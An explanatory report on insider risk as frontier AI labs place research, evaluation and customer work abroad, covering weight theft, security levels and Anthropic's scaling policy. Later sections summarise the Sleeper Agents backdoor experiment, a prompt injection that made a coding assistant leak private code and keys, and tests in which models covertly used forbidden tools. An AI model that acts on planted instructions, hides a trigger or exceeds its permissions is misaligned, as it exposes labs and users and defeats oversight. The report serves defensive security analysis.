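# Safety Culture and Insider Risk When Frontier AI Labs Move Engineering and Evaluation Work Abroad

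## Which work do frontier labs do abroad, and who does it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are headquartered in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, Google's AI arm, is based in London. All three have staff in more than one country, and OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on other organisations to help build and test their models.

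This spread of work bears on both insider risk and safety culture. Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to a lab's systems, premises or secrets causes harm, whether by intent, under pressure or by mistake. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that decide whether people notice, report and act on danger. People discussing either tend to confuse three facts about a job: where it is done, who employs the worker, and whether the worker has more access than the task needs. An engineer on a lab's payroll in London may have very wide access, and so may an outside tester in California, while a data labeller in Nairobi may have almost none.

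### What the work consists of

A trained AI model is stored as a set of computer files containing numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the lab's safeguards, because the lab can no longer filter requests or close an abuser's account. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so a lab may not notice a theft.

Training sets a model's weights. Software feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Later rounds adjust them again, using people's judgements of the model's answers or automatic scores. The people who work on training mostly run experiments. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training*, an undated advertisement for a post in London, lists duties that include designing new architectures (the layout of the calculations inside a model), scaling up the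 promising ones, analysing experiments and finding out why a new version performs worse than an old one. The resulting know-how, often called algorithmic insights, is held in code, documents and people's memories, so a researcher who changes employer takes some of it along even without copying any files.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and labs run many of them before a release. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and others measure whether a model handles a customer's paperwork correctly. When a company announces that an overseas office will do "evaluation", it could mean either kind.

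Red-teaming means trying to make a model or system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer can do a lot through the same chat window that customers use. Harder tests may require more access, such as a version of the model without its usual safeguards or a view of its internal workings.

### Own staff and outside organisations

Offshoring means having work done outside the lab's home country, by its own staff or by another firm. Outsourcing means having another firm do the work, in any country. A lab that owns and staffs an overseas office, known as a captive centre, is offshoring without outsourcing.

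| | In the lab's home country | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab's own staff** | OpenAI and Anthropic employees in San Francisco | OpenAI in London and Dublin; Anthropic in Tokyo, Bengaluru and Singapore |
| **Another organisation's staff** | METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's systems | Karya in India, which is building evaluations with Anthropic; workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI |

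Google DeepMind is hard to place in this table because its headquarters are in London but its owner is American. It has about 2,000 people in the UK, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*. To an official in Washington, those people work abroad, but to the lab, its staff in California are the ones far from headquarters. DeepMind's London researchers should be among the least affected if distance from leadership weakens safety norms, but they are as exposed as anyone if the risk comes from keeping weights and secrets under another country's laws. Nationality also complicates the classification, since US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export.

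### Model development in London

Of the two San Francisco labs' overseas offices, OpenAI's London office has the best-documented role in building models. ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* reports that it opened in mid-2023 as the company's first office outside the United States. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. Tech.eu reported that about 30 researchers worked there at the time and had already contributed to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and the language model GPT-5.2. The company promised further investment but didn't give a figure.

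According to the announcement, these researchers would "own key components" of frontier model development, strengthening the work on data, evaluation, reliability and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). At technology companies, owning a component means making the decisions about it and answering for the result. The London researchers would therefore make some decisions themselves, including some about safety, rather than only carry out instructions from California.

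Job advertisements support this, though a vacancy doesn't show that anyone has been hired. The training post described above involves working on OpenAI's flagship models and contributing to the infrastructure on which they train and run. It requires three days a week in the London office, and OpenAI does not consider applications for remote work. A second London post, advertised in OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety*, involves measuring harmful uses of the company's products, detecting fraud and coordinated misuse, and checking how well its safety classifiers flag dangerous or abusive content. That person would study behavioural and product data, a different kind of sensitive material from model weights.

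The thirty researchers are only part of OpenAI's British operation. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025. The two figures come from slightly different dates, but they suggest that most of OpenAI's British employees did not work in research.

### Customer work in Dublin and Bengaluru

Dublin, the site of OpenAI's European headquarters, is growing faster in announced jobs. Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin* reports that OpenAI had more than 120 employees in Ireland in October 2026. The company announced 250 new jobs there in July and another 200 in October. Some of the October jobs will support an "applied AI lab", the company's second, according to *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, Applied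 AI Lab, in Dublin* (Kitson, 2026) says the expansion is meant to strengthen OpenAI's technical and operational presence in Ireland and to help European businesses use AI, which is very different work from training a new model.

The offices in India follow the same pattern. Anthropic opened one in Bengaluru in February 2026, its second in Asia after Tokyo, and said its staff there would offer technical help to large companies and startups that build on Claude. According to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, its senior appointments in India by August were a managing director, a head of policy and external affairs, and a head of applied AI, none of which is a research post.

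More recent vacancies look similar. *What global AI companies are hiring for in India* (2026), from the business site Makhana Mornings, reviewed selected Bengaluru listings from both labs on 20 November 2026. OpenAI wanted a manager to hire and coach architects, the engineers who help big customers move from trying out a model to relying on it. Anthropic wanted an architect to work out where Claude fits into a customer's business, connect it to existing systems and develop tests of how well it does the customer's tasks. Those tests are evaluations in the everyday commercial sense. Neither listing described a role in training a new model. The review covered only some listings, so it cannot rule out other kinds of hiring. When Anthropic opened the office, it spoke of recruiting for "a wide array of roles".

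Anthropic's next step in India is also applied. On 3 December 2026 it announced an "applied frontier AI lab", due to start work in early 2027. A small team of local engineers will work with government agencies, national institutions and nonprofits on tasks that could range from citizen services to cyber defence, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). Faisal's *Anthropic to Open an Applied Frontier AI Lab in India* (2026) reports that the engineers will be based in Bengaluru and Delhi and use Anthropic's existing models. TMTPost's *Anthropic计划在印度设立应用前沿AI实验室，预计2027年初运营* (2026) adds that the lab will do no research and development on foundation models, the large general models that underlie products like Claude.

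OpenAI develops models in London, an expensive city, while the known posts in Bengaluru are for customer work. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that American labs are shifting model training to low-wage countries. Customer work also carries risks, because an engineer who connects Claude to a bank's systems handles the bank's confidential information, and an engineer in the planned Indian lab may handle a government's. But engineers can do this work with the same access to the model as any customer, without access to the weights.

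### The contractor layer

Outside organisations do several kinds of work for labs. Data labellers annotate text, images or model outputs to train models. Specialists such as programmers, doctors and lawyers write model answers and grade the AI's responses. Red-teamers and evaluators look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. A labeller typically sees one item at a time on a web page and doesn't need access to model weights or code. An evaluator may need much more access, which makes evaluation the contract work most relevant to insider risk.

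Two older cases give some idea of the labelling work. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that they had hired about 40 contractors, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, to write and rank answers for one of the first models trained to follow instructions. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which wanted a tool to detect such text. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, Sama, had its headquarters in San Francisco. A lab can therefore hire a company in its own city and have the work done on another continent, which the address on the contract would not show.

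Anthropic's Indian evaluations are a newer example. More than a billion people in India speak one of over a dozen officially recognised languages, and AI models still perform worse in those languages than in English. Anthropic gathered better training data in ten of them, including Hindi and Urdu, and is now building evaluations of locally relevant tasks in fields such as farming and law. Its partners are Karya, an Indian data organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Experts from Indian nonprofits are also helping. Anthropic intends to publish the finished tests, so there is little in them to steal. It has not announced how many people are working on them or whether it pays its partners.

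Anthropic is giving what it calls "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For security purposes, the team's members are insiders, although they work for another organisation and the arrangement does not depend on work being done abroad. Anthropic is also in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Commercial firms do similar testing. One is Irregular, a security company founded in Israel that was involved in evaluation failures in 2026.

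Few headcounts of these contract workers exist, and the figure of 40 contractors dates from before ChatGPT. Counts of a lab's own employees therefore leave out an unknown number of people who help build and test its models.

### Why labs put work abroad

OpenAI said it chose London for the UK's "world-class talent" in machine learning and the sciences, along with its universities and research institutions. Companies tend to flatter the countries they expand into, so the statement is weak evidence by itself. It is believable, though, because a rival can recruit from DeepMind's 2,000 British employees, and OpenAI pays its staff in Britain as if they were hard to recruit.

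OpenAI's UK staff costs came to £258 million in 2025, mostly salaries and share awards, which Ingham worked out at about £2.3 million a head. The advertised salary for the London training post runs from £170,000 to £445,000 before equity, so shares probably account for most of the average. Comparable figures for San Francisco would be needed to show whether London saves OpenAI money, but an average of £2.3 million makes cheap labour an implausible motive for opening the office. Low pay is much better documented among contractors, as the Kenyan wages show. There is little evidence on whether labour costs drew Anthropic to Bengaluru. When it opened the office there, Anthropic cited the market and local talent, and did not mention labour costs. Aishwarya Lakshmi T listed cheaper data centres and tax incentives among India's attractions, but these lower the cost of running models, and the same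 article described adoption by Indian companies as the bigger aim.

Visa rules are a plausible reason for labs to move work abroad, but the evidence is only indirect. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that changes to immigration policies, in the US or elsewhere, "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees". *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses this warning alongside the dispute over the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. The Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions in September 2025. A federal judge struck it down in June 2026, contradicting an earlier ruling by another judge. The administration appealed, and in late October court orders were still blocking collection of the fee. By then the government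 had also proposed a separate charge of $103,265. A company that cannot bring an engineer to California has an obvious reason to employ that engineer in London or Bengaluru, but Anthropic did not tell investors that it was moving work abroad for this reason.

OpenAI's stated reasons for London and Anthropic's for Bengaluru don't include time zones, so it is a guess that time zones influenced either choice. They come up often in discussions of offshoring because an office in India can pick up work when staff in California go home.

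The strongest evidence is for the desire to be near customers, at least for Dublin and Bengaluru. India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and nearly half of Claude use there is for computer and mathematical tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue in India doubled between October 2025, when it announced its expansion there, and the opening of the Bengaluru office. The vacancies closely fit this motive, as does the work on Indian languages, which people who speak them and know the local law and farming can do better than a team in San Francisco.

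### What the labs have not disclosed

Public figures for staff at frontier labs are mostly totals, with few breakdowns by country. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which gave no breakdown by country. An undated count of vacancies by TrueUp, a job-tracking site, offers a rough substitute. Of 378 openings at Anthropic, 291 were in the United States, including 267 in the San Francisco Bay Area, which leaves at most 87, or 23%, for the rest of the world. Vacancies show where a company is growing but are weak evidence of where its staff already work. Anthropic's growth also complicates any study of its overseas offices. At least four in five of its employees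 joined after the end of 2024, so most of the staff in San Francisco are new too.

The more serious gap is that OpenAI and Anthropic describe duties but not access permissions in their job advertisements and office announcements. A researcher who works on training flagship models must be able to start experiments on them and see the results, but may or may not be able to copy the weights. A lab can let someone in London send instructions to a computing cluster in the United States and read back measurements while blocking any transfer of the files. It can also give the same person full read access. The advertisement for the training post is compatible with both arrangements, and the choice between them affects the risk of theft far more than whether the researcher works in London or San Francisco. The phrase "employee-like access" is no clearer, since employees' own access varies.

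The location of a lab's staff also doesn't show where its model weights are. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reported that Anthropic serves Indian customers from computers in India, using capacity rented through Amazon's cloud service. A computer needs the weights to run the model, so a copy must be on those computers, even though Anthropic is not known to employ anyone in India who trains models. The security of that copy depends on Amazon's staff and systems as well as Anthropic's.

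## What could an insider abroad steal, leak or damage?

An insider abroad could steal a model's weights, such as the copies of Claude's weights on rented computers in India. An insider could also pass on a lab's research know-how, misuse a model before its release, leak test questions, hand over passwords, or tamper with the data and code that shape the next model. These acts require different kinds of access, so a lab can expose some assets to an overseas office but not others.

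### Model weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of how to protect frontier models on weights because they combine the computing power, data and research that a lab has put into a model. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while running a large model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. A thief who copied the weights would pay only the running cost. The thief would also need the model's architecture, but many more people have to know that, and an engineer can memorise it.

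Few jobs require copying the weights. Engineers who manage training clusters or customer-facing servers may need control of the machines that store the weights. Researchers need to run and adjust models, but RAND found that most uses do not require unrestricted read access. Customer engineers and data labellers need no access to the weights. An overseas office can therefore do a great deal of work while the weights stay on a few guarded servers.

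A lab cannot undo a theft of weights. It can change its passwords and go to court, but the copy keeps working, and the thief can train away the model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The copy loses commercial value as better models appear, but it may remain just as dangerous, as RAND's Sella Nevo explained in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker releases a more capable one.

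### Algorithmic insights

With help from 20 experts, a second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), catalogued 44 ways of obtaining a lab's know-how. Six were new to RAND's framework, including learning from former employees, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing out a secret in seemingly innocent conversation.

A lab can keep its weights on guarded central servers, but its insights are scattered across files, conversations and memories, and a valuable one may fit into a few sentences. Copying terabytes of weights also takes time and network capacity, which gives the lab a chance to notice. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, assumed that a thief would have to move about two terabytes to take a frontier model's weights, but only one kilobyte, or roughly 170 words, to take a useful share of a month's secrets. The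 ratio is two billion to one (Dean gives a million, which appears to be a slip).

Research staff need insights to do their jobs. A researcher in London responsible for a component of a frontier model has to know how it works and which alternatives failed. A lab can let that person use the weights without letting them copy the files, but they cannot improve a training method without knowing what it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore most emphasise compartmentalisation, which means telling people only about their own part of the work. Customer engineers do not need to know unpublished training methods, though they may hear about them if a lab's internal chats and meetings are open to all staff.

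A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to turn a stolen insight into a working model, so the insight is worth most to a rival lab or a state with its own AI programme. For them it can be worth more than a set of weights, because it improves every model they later train. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. A stolen insight can't be taken back, but it gives an advantage only until other people discover it independently or find something better, which can take weeks or years.

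### Unreleased models

Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way for about six months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and that the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. An insider could use such a model to launch a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon without stealing any files.

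Many technical employees have a reason to use the newest model, and outside evaluators and red-teamers may have to. Some testers need "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, to find out what the model can do. A contractor who reaches a helpful-only version through a web page could misuse it as effectively as an employee at headquarters. Permission to fine-tune a model (train it further) is riskier still because the user can remove refusals that the lab put in. The lab can close an account in minutes, but the user keeps any malware or instructions the model has already produced.

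### Test material and credentials

Evaluators need test questions, and usually the model's answers too. If the questions leak and end up in a model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has seen them before. The results can be more sensitive than the questions, because an attacker could reuse a list of prompts that got past a model's safeguards. A lab can usually repair this kind of damage by writing new questions and fixing the safeguards, though this takes time. Questions that contain dangerous biological knowledge are an exception, since publishing them would spread that knowledge.

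Credentials include passwords, access tokens and the keys that let one program use another. Nearly every technical job involves some. Their value depends on what they give access to, and an attacker often starts with a minor system and collects more credentials there. Attackers breached the US Office of Personnel Management with credentials stolen from a subcontractor. Carelessness exposes many more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contained an unprotected secret. A lab can cancel a credential as soon as someone notices the loss, but by then the attacker may have taken something the lab cannot recover.

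### Training data and code

After sabotage, a lab still has its data and code but can't trust them. Delaney and colleagues warn that an insider could corrupt artificial training data, training code, safety evaluations, or the AI systems that grade other models' work. Data labellers matter more for sabotage than for theft, because even a labeller in Nairobi with no access to weights or secrets contributes to the model. But one person's labels are a tiny share of the total, and a lab can give the same item to several people and compare their answers. A programmer with permission to change training code could do more harm with a single edit.

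Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment shows why tampering may be hard to reverse. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers controlled the training, so the experiment does not show that a contractor could plant such a trigger unnoticed. A lab that finds tampering can restore clean data and repeat the training run. Detecting tampering is harder, and the lab would also have to work out which later models had learned from the affected one.

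### Why insiders do harm, and what location changes

Official definitions differ on whether a careless person counts as an insider threat. According to *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI and personnel security, the British government's authority on personnel security for many years defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. American definitions also cover people who do harm by accident, as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. The American definitions suit AI labs better, since a researcher who talks too freely can reveal the same secret that a spy could steal.

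**Malicious insiders** act from conviction or resentment, or because a foreign intelligence service placed them in the job. Ana Montes, who opposed American policy in Central America, passed US secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001 while working in American intelligence. Moving an office does not obviously make such people more common, but it may affect how well a lab spots a planted candidate. A recruiter in San Francisco could struggle to check a foreign CV, and a local manager who knows the universities and employers on it might do better.

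**Bribed insiders** may be easier to recruit where pay is low. A Kenyan labeller working full-time at $2 an hour, the top of the range, would earn about $4,200 a year, less than the $5,000 bribe Dean imagined for an office cleaner. OpenAI's British staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025. On RAND's scale of attackers, a criminal syndicate has up to $1 million for an entire operation and a leading state agency has up to $10 million, so only the state agency could match that British average.

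The labellers had few secrets to sell, however. Low pay matters most when it comes with wide access, as it might for a junior systems administrator at a contractor. It also matters more for thefts that a small bribe could buy, such as a photograph of a whiteboard. It matters less for model weights, because they are worth so much that a state could outbid almost any salary, in California or elsewhere.

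**Coerced insiders** act under threat. Some governments force people to cooperate by imprisoning or torturing their relatives, Nevo said in the interview. A recruiter may also ask for a harmless favour, then for slightly more each time, and finally threaten to expose what the person has done. The host state matters because it controls the police and the border. RAND warned that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil. Officials can also open an employee's laptop at an airport under the pretext of a security check.

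These risks depend on which government is involved, so it would be a mistake to give every overseas office the same rating. Where an employee's family lives can matter as much as where the employee works. An engineer in San Francisco whose parents live under a coercive government may be more exposed than a colleague in Dublin with no such ties.

**Careless insiders** worried RAND's experts a great deal, especially people who reveal too much at conferences or social events. Splitting a team between countries adds opportunities for mistakes. Colleagues in different time zones have to write down what they might otherwise say in person, which creates more documents to protect. They also travel more, and they can't ask in person whether a strange email is genuine. If a small overseas team works in a shared office, outsiders may also see its screens. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight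 countries, testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking, and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

A lab can withdraw employees' access to the weights when they leave, but they keep the insights they learned, so high turnover increases the number of people who know them. Suppose 200 people know a method that stays valuable for two years, and a quarter of them leave and are replaced each year. After two years, about 300 people know it, 100 of them outside the lab. An overseas office that loses staff faster than headquarters adds more people to that total than its share of headcount would suggest.

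Colleagues are one of the better defences. According to Nevo, the people around someone who has been compromised usually suspect something, so a lot depends on whether they report it. Members of a small, stable office abroad may notice more than employees at a headquarters full of newcomers, but a contractor may not know whom to tell at the lab, or may fear that their employer will lose the contract.

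### How the number of people with access changes the risk

A simple calculation shows how the risk of theft depends on the number of people with access. It is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people at AI labs misuse their access. Suppose that *n* people can copy the weights, that each has a 0.05% chance (*p*) of doing so for an outsider in a given year, and that each decides independently. The chance that one person doesn't is 1 − *p*, and the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person does is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

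| Illustrative case | At least one betrayal in a year | Two or more people |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people with access | 10% | 0.5% |
| The same 200, plus an overseas office of 500 without access | 10% | 0.5% |
| 800 people with access | 33% | 6% |
| 150 people at 0.05% and 50 abroad at 0.2% | 16% | 1.4% |
| 200 people, plus a 1% chance that a state recruits several together | 10% | 1.5% |

The overseas office of 500 changes nothing because *n* counts people with access, not employees. If the lab gave all 500 access, in addition to the original 200 people, *n* would rise to 700 and the risk to about 30%, just as it would if the 500 worked in San Francisco. The count also depends on the asset, so a cleaner who can see whiteboards belongs in *n* for insights but not for weights.

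Location affects the total risk by changing *p*. In the fourth case, the people abroad are four times as likely to betray the lab, perhaps because they earn less or face pressure from the host state. They are a quarter of those with access but account for more than half of the expected betrayals. Cutting their number from 50 to 10 would lower the total risk to about 9%, slightly below the original figure for 200 people. If the people abroad instead had a *p* of only 0.02%, basing 50 of the 200 there would reduce the risk to about 8%.

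If a lab requires two people to approve any copying of the weights, one dishonest person can't steal them alone. The chance that two or more of the 200 betray the lab in the same year is only about 0.5%, but that figure assumes that people act independently. They don't if an intelligence service recruits friends or puts pressure on a whole office. Adding a 1% yearly chance of such a group betrayal hardly changes the risk of at least one traitor but triples the risk of two or more. A lab that relies on pairs of approvers would do better to choose the two people from different offices.

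These percentages depend on the assumed *p*, and other people have assumed much higher values. Nevo considered 50 employees, each of whom a chief executive was 98% sure would not steal the weights, and calculated an almost two-thirds chance of a leak. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the staff with privileged access at a leading American lab were already compromised, roughly the share of spies among the most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, a group of 200 would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised person. Nevo's implied 2% and Dean's 0.5% are not annual rates, so they are not strictly comparable with 0.05%. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of granting access than for predicting a theft.

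### Access through AI agents

Counting the people with access is harder when engineers work through AI agents, which use a model to carry out a series of steps such as reading code, changing it and running tests. An agent needs its own permissions or those of the person directing it. A lab that wants one agent to help everybody may give it access to most of the company's code. An engineer who cannot open a restricted project can then learn how the project works by asking the agent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this way around access controls and note that such a leak may be accidental.

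Suppose 20 people may read a sensitive project, but 400 engineers in several countries can direct an agent that can also read it. If each person has a 0.05% chance of betraying the lab in a given year, the yearly risk of at least one betrayal rises from 1% to 18%, although the project's official access list still has 20 names. An overseas office that appears to have no access would then add to the risk.

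Limiting the agent to the engineer's own permissions closes this gap but leaves a smaller one, because people often keep permissions from old projects and an agent can search in minutes through files its user would never have opened. Outsiders may also be able to take control of the agent. In 2025 researchers showed that planted instructions could make GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, leak source code and access keys from a victim's private projects. An engineer could cause such a leak just by using the assistant. Labs cannot easily solve the problem by keeping agents' permissions narrow, because agents that automate AI research need extensive access to code, training systems and computing power.

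An agent may also exceed its permissions without anyone asking it to. In tests, models have covertly tried to use tools they were not allowed to use. Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat AI models with privileged access as insiders. Most of their evidence comes from controlled tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work.

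## Do labs' security commitments cover staff and contractors abroad?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic distinguishes between staff at home and abroad in its main current security commitments. The same promises therefore cover an engineer in Bengaluru and one in San Francisco, but the companies don't explain how they vet or monitor people in other countries. They promise less about contractors. Cloud companies hold copies of the model weights on their computers, and there has been an open dispute about those companies' staff.

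### RAND's five security levels

Several labs and security groups measure their plans against a scale that RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a lab at that level could probably stop and includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | What the level assumes about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not covered |
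| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Not covered, although they are among the biggest remaining risks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | The lab cuts the number of people with access and runs an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | The lab adds an advanced programme, occasional integrity tests of employees and measures against third-party access |
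| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The lab supervises everyone who has physical access |

A lab at SL2 can follow good industry practice and still have little defence against an engineer who decides to copy the weights. To reach SL3, it has to assume that an attacker may already have legitimate access. Authorised people work with the weights through software that hinders copying, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. SL3 also affects contractors, because the lab has to hold its suppliers to a security standard that matches its own.

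RAND points out that a thief can take a poorly protected copy of the weights even if the lab's defences are otherwise comprehensive. If a lab has SL4 protection in California but keeps a less protected copy in a rented data centre abroad, the weights are only as secure as the copy abroad.

The levels are based on expert judgement rather than tests of real labs. RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and most considered insiders a serious risk, but they disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If the limit were 30, for example, an overseas research office might have no one with direct access. RAND thought that better copy-resistant software would ease this conflict.

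### What the SL5 draft adds on vetting and access

RAND concluded in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft standard. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to it, but it does not bind either company.

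Under the draft, a lab gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Everyone completes a long background disclosure modelled on the SF-86, the US government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the candidate and referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

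People in more sensitive jobs also accept more limits on their private lives. At SenL-3 and above, they report foreign contacts and face restrictions on second jobs. At SenL-4 and above, they also give notice of travel. A lab would have to adapt the foreign-contact rule for an overseas office. Nearly everyone an engineer meets in Bengaluru is a foreign contact to an American employer, so applying the rule literally would produce many useless reports.

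The access rules are stricter still. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected rooms without an escort, so suppliers' staff and even SenL-4 employees need a SenL-5 escort throughout. Two authorised people must be in the rooms at all times, and two people must approve critical operations on the weights. The draft extends vetting to outside developers, who also receive sensitivity levels, and requires main contractors to pass the lab's security requirements on to their subcontractors.

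These rules allow overseas offices in principle. The protected network, which has no connection to the internet, may link several sites if each meets the same standards. Each store of weights must stay within a single facility, but researchers elsewhere could run experiments from shielded rooms. The draft has no rule for vetting those researchers if they work abroad. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for "non-US citizens and international offices" among their open questions. They also doubt that a private company can vet people well enough in any country without a government's help, and note that privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring.

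### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards that Anthropic had to adopt as its models became more dangerous. These are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels (SLs). RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic left the most important insiders out of ASL-3.

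Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, promised strong protection against most attempts to steal model weights. It covered attacks by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees, but excluded insiders it called sophisticated and those compromised by a state. Previously, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

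Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. They had permanent access to systems that process model weights or could request it for a limited time, while basic insiders had no access. Of the two groups, the ASL-3 standard covered only basic insiders, so it excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights, wherever they worked. For example, it covered a customer engineer in Bengaluru who could not reach those systems, but not an engineer in San Francisco who could.

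Eight days later, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4. Critics objected that the company had weakened its commitment just before having to meet it.

Anthropic gives its explanation in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-3 dealt partly with models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's refusals on almost any subject) was more likely than theft to lead to this. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model. The other danger was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which would not require stealing the weights.

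The comparison with jailbreaks is partly valid, since a jailbreak can spread online without an insider's help. But Anthropic can't recall stolen weights the way it can patch a jailbreak, so the argument depends heavily on how few people could steal them.

That number is uncertain. One critic estimated that an Anthropic employee's interpretation of the definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when the critic had expected 50 to 100. Neither figure is official, but the difference is important. If each person had a 0.05% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5% with 100 people and 71% with 2,500.

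Much of the gap came from a disagreement about cloud companies. The critic argued that "insiders" naturally meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. Staff and executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft would then be outsiders. On this reading, Anthropic could not keep its promise to stop corporate espionage teams, because a cloud company could send such a team into its own data centre, where it would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude.

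The Anthropic employee replied that an insider was anyone with authorised access, which is similar to how the US government uses the term. Under that definition, the standard did not cover cloud staff with access to the weights. The employee considered this reasonable because the main concern at that level of capability was individuals and small terrorist groups, and because companies already had their own reasons to limit and vet the people with access. But the employee agreed to push for clearer wording.

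The critic's reading fits the policy's wording better. Anthropic addressed partners' data centres separately and promised to document how models there would meet the standard, which would make little sense if it had already excluded everyone who worked in them. The employee had the stronger argument about the risk. A cloud company caught stealing a customer's model could face prosecution and would lose its other customers' trust, and the critic also thought such a theft unlikely. A technician acting alone is a more ordinary worry. Under the critic's reading, Anthropic had promised to protect the weights of the copies of Claude on rented computers in India from Amazon's staff there. Under the employee's reading, it had not.

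Despite the exclusion, Anthropic had some controls on insiders. Anthropic (2026) still displays a list of planned ASL-3 measures from October 2024, many of which were already in place at the time. The measures included clearance levels for employees, temporary access to the weights with a colleague's approval, and fake weights to expose intruders. But Anthropic described the list as non-binding, so outsiders could not hold the company to it.

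### Anthropic's wording now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fixed lists of controls for future models, which it had come to consider too rigid. In the version of 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders now appears only in the change log, but the new promise does not reverse it, because the ASL-3 protections were designed without those insiders in mind.

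Anthropic sets a much higher standard in its recommendations for the whole industry. It argues that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would mean restricting employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", and would probably require security at roughly SL4. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because a lab that paused while its rivals continued might leave the world less safe.

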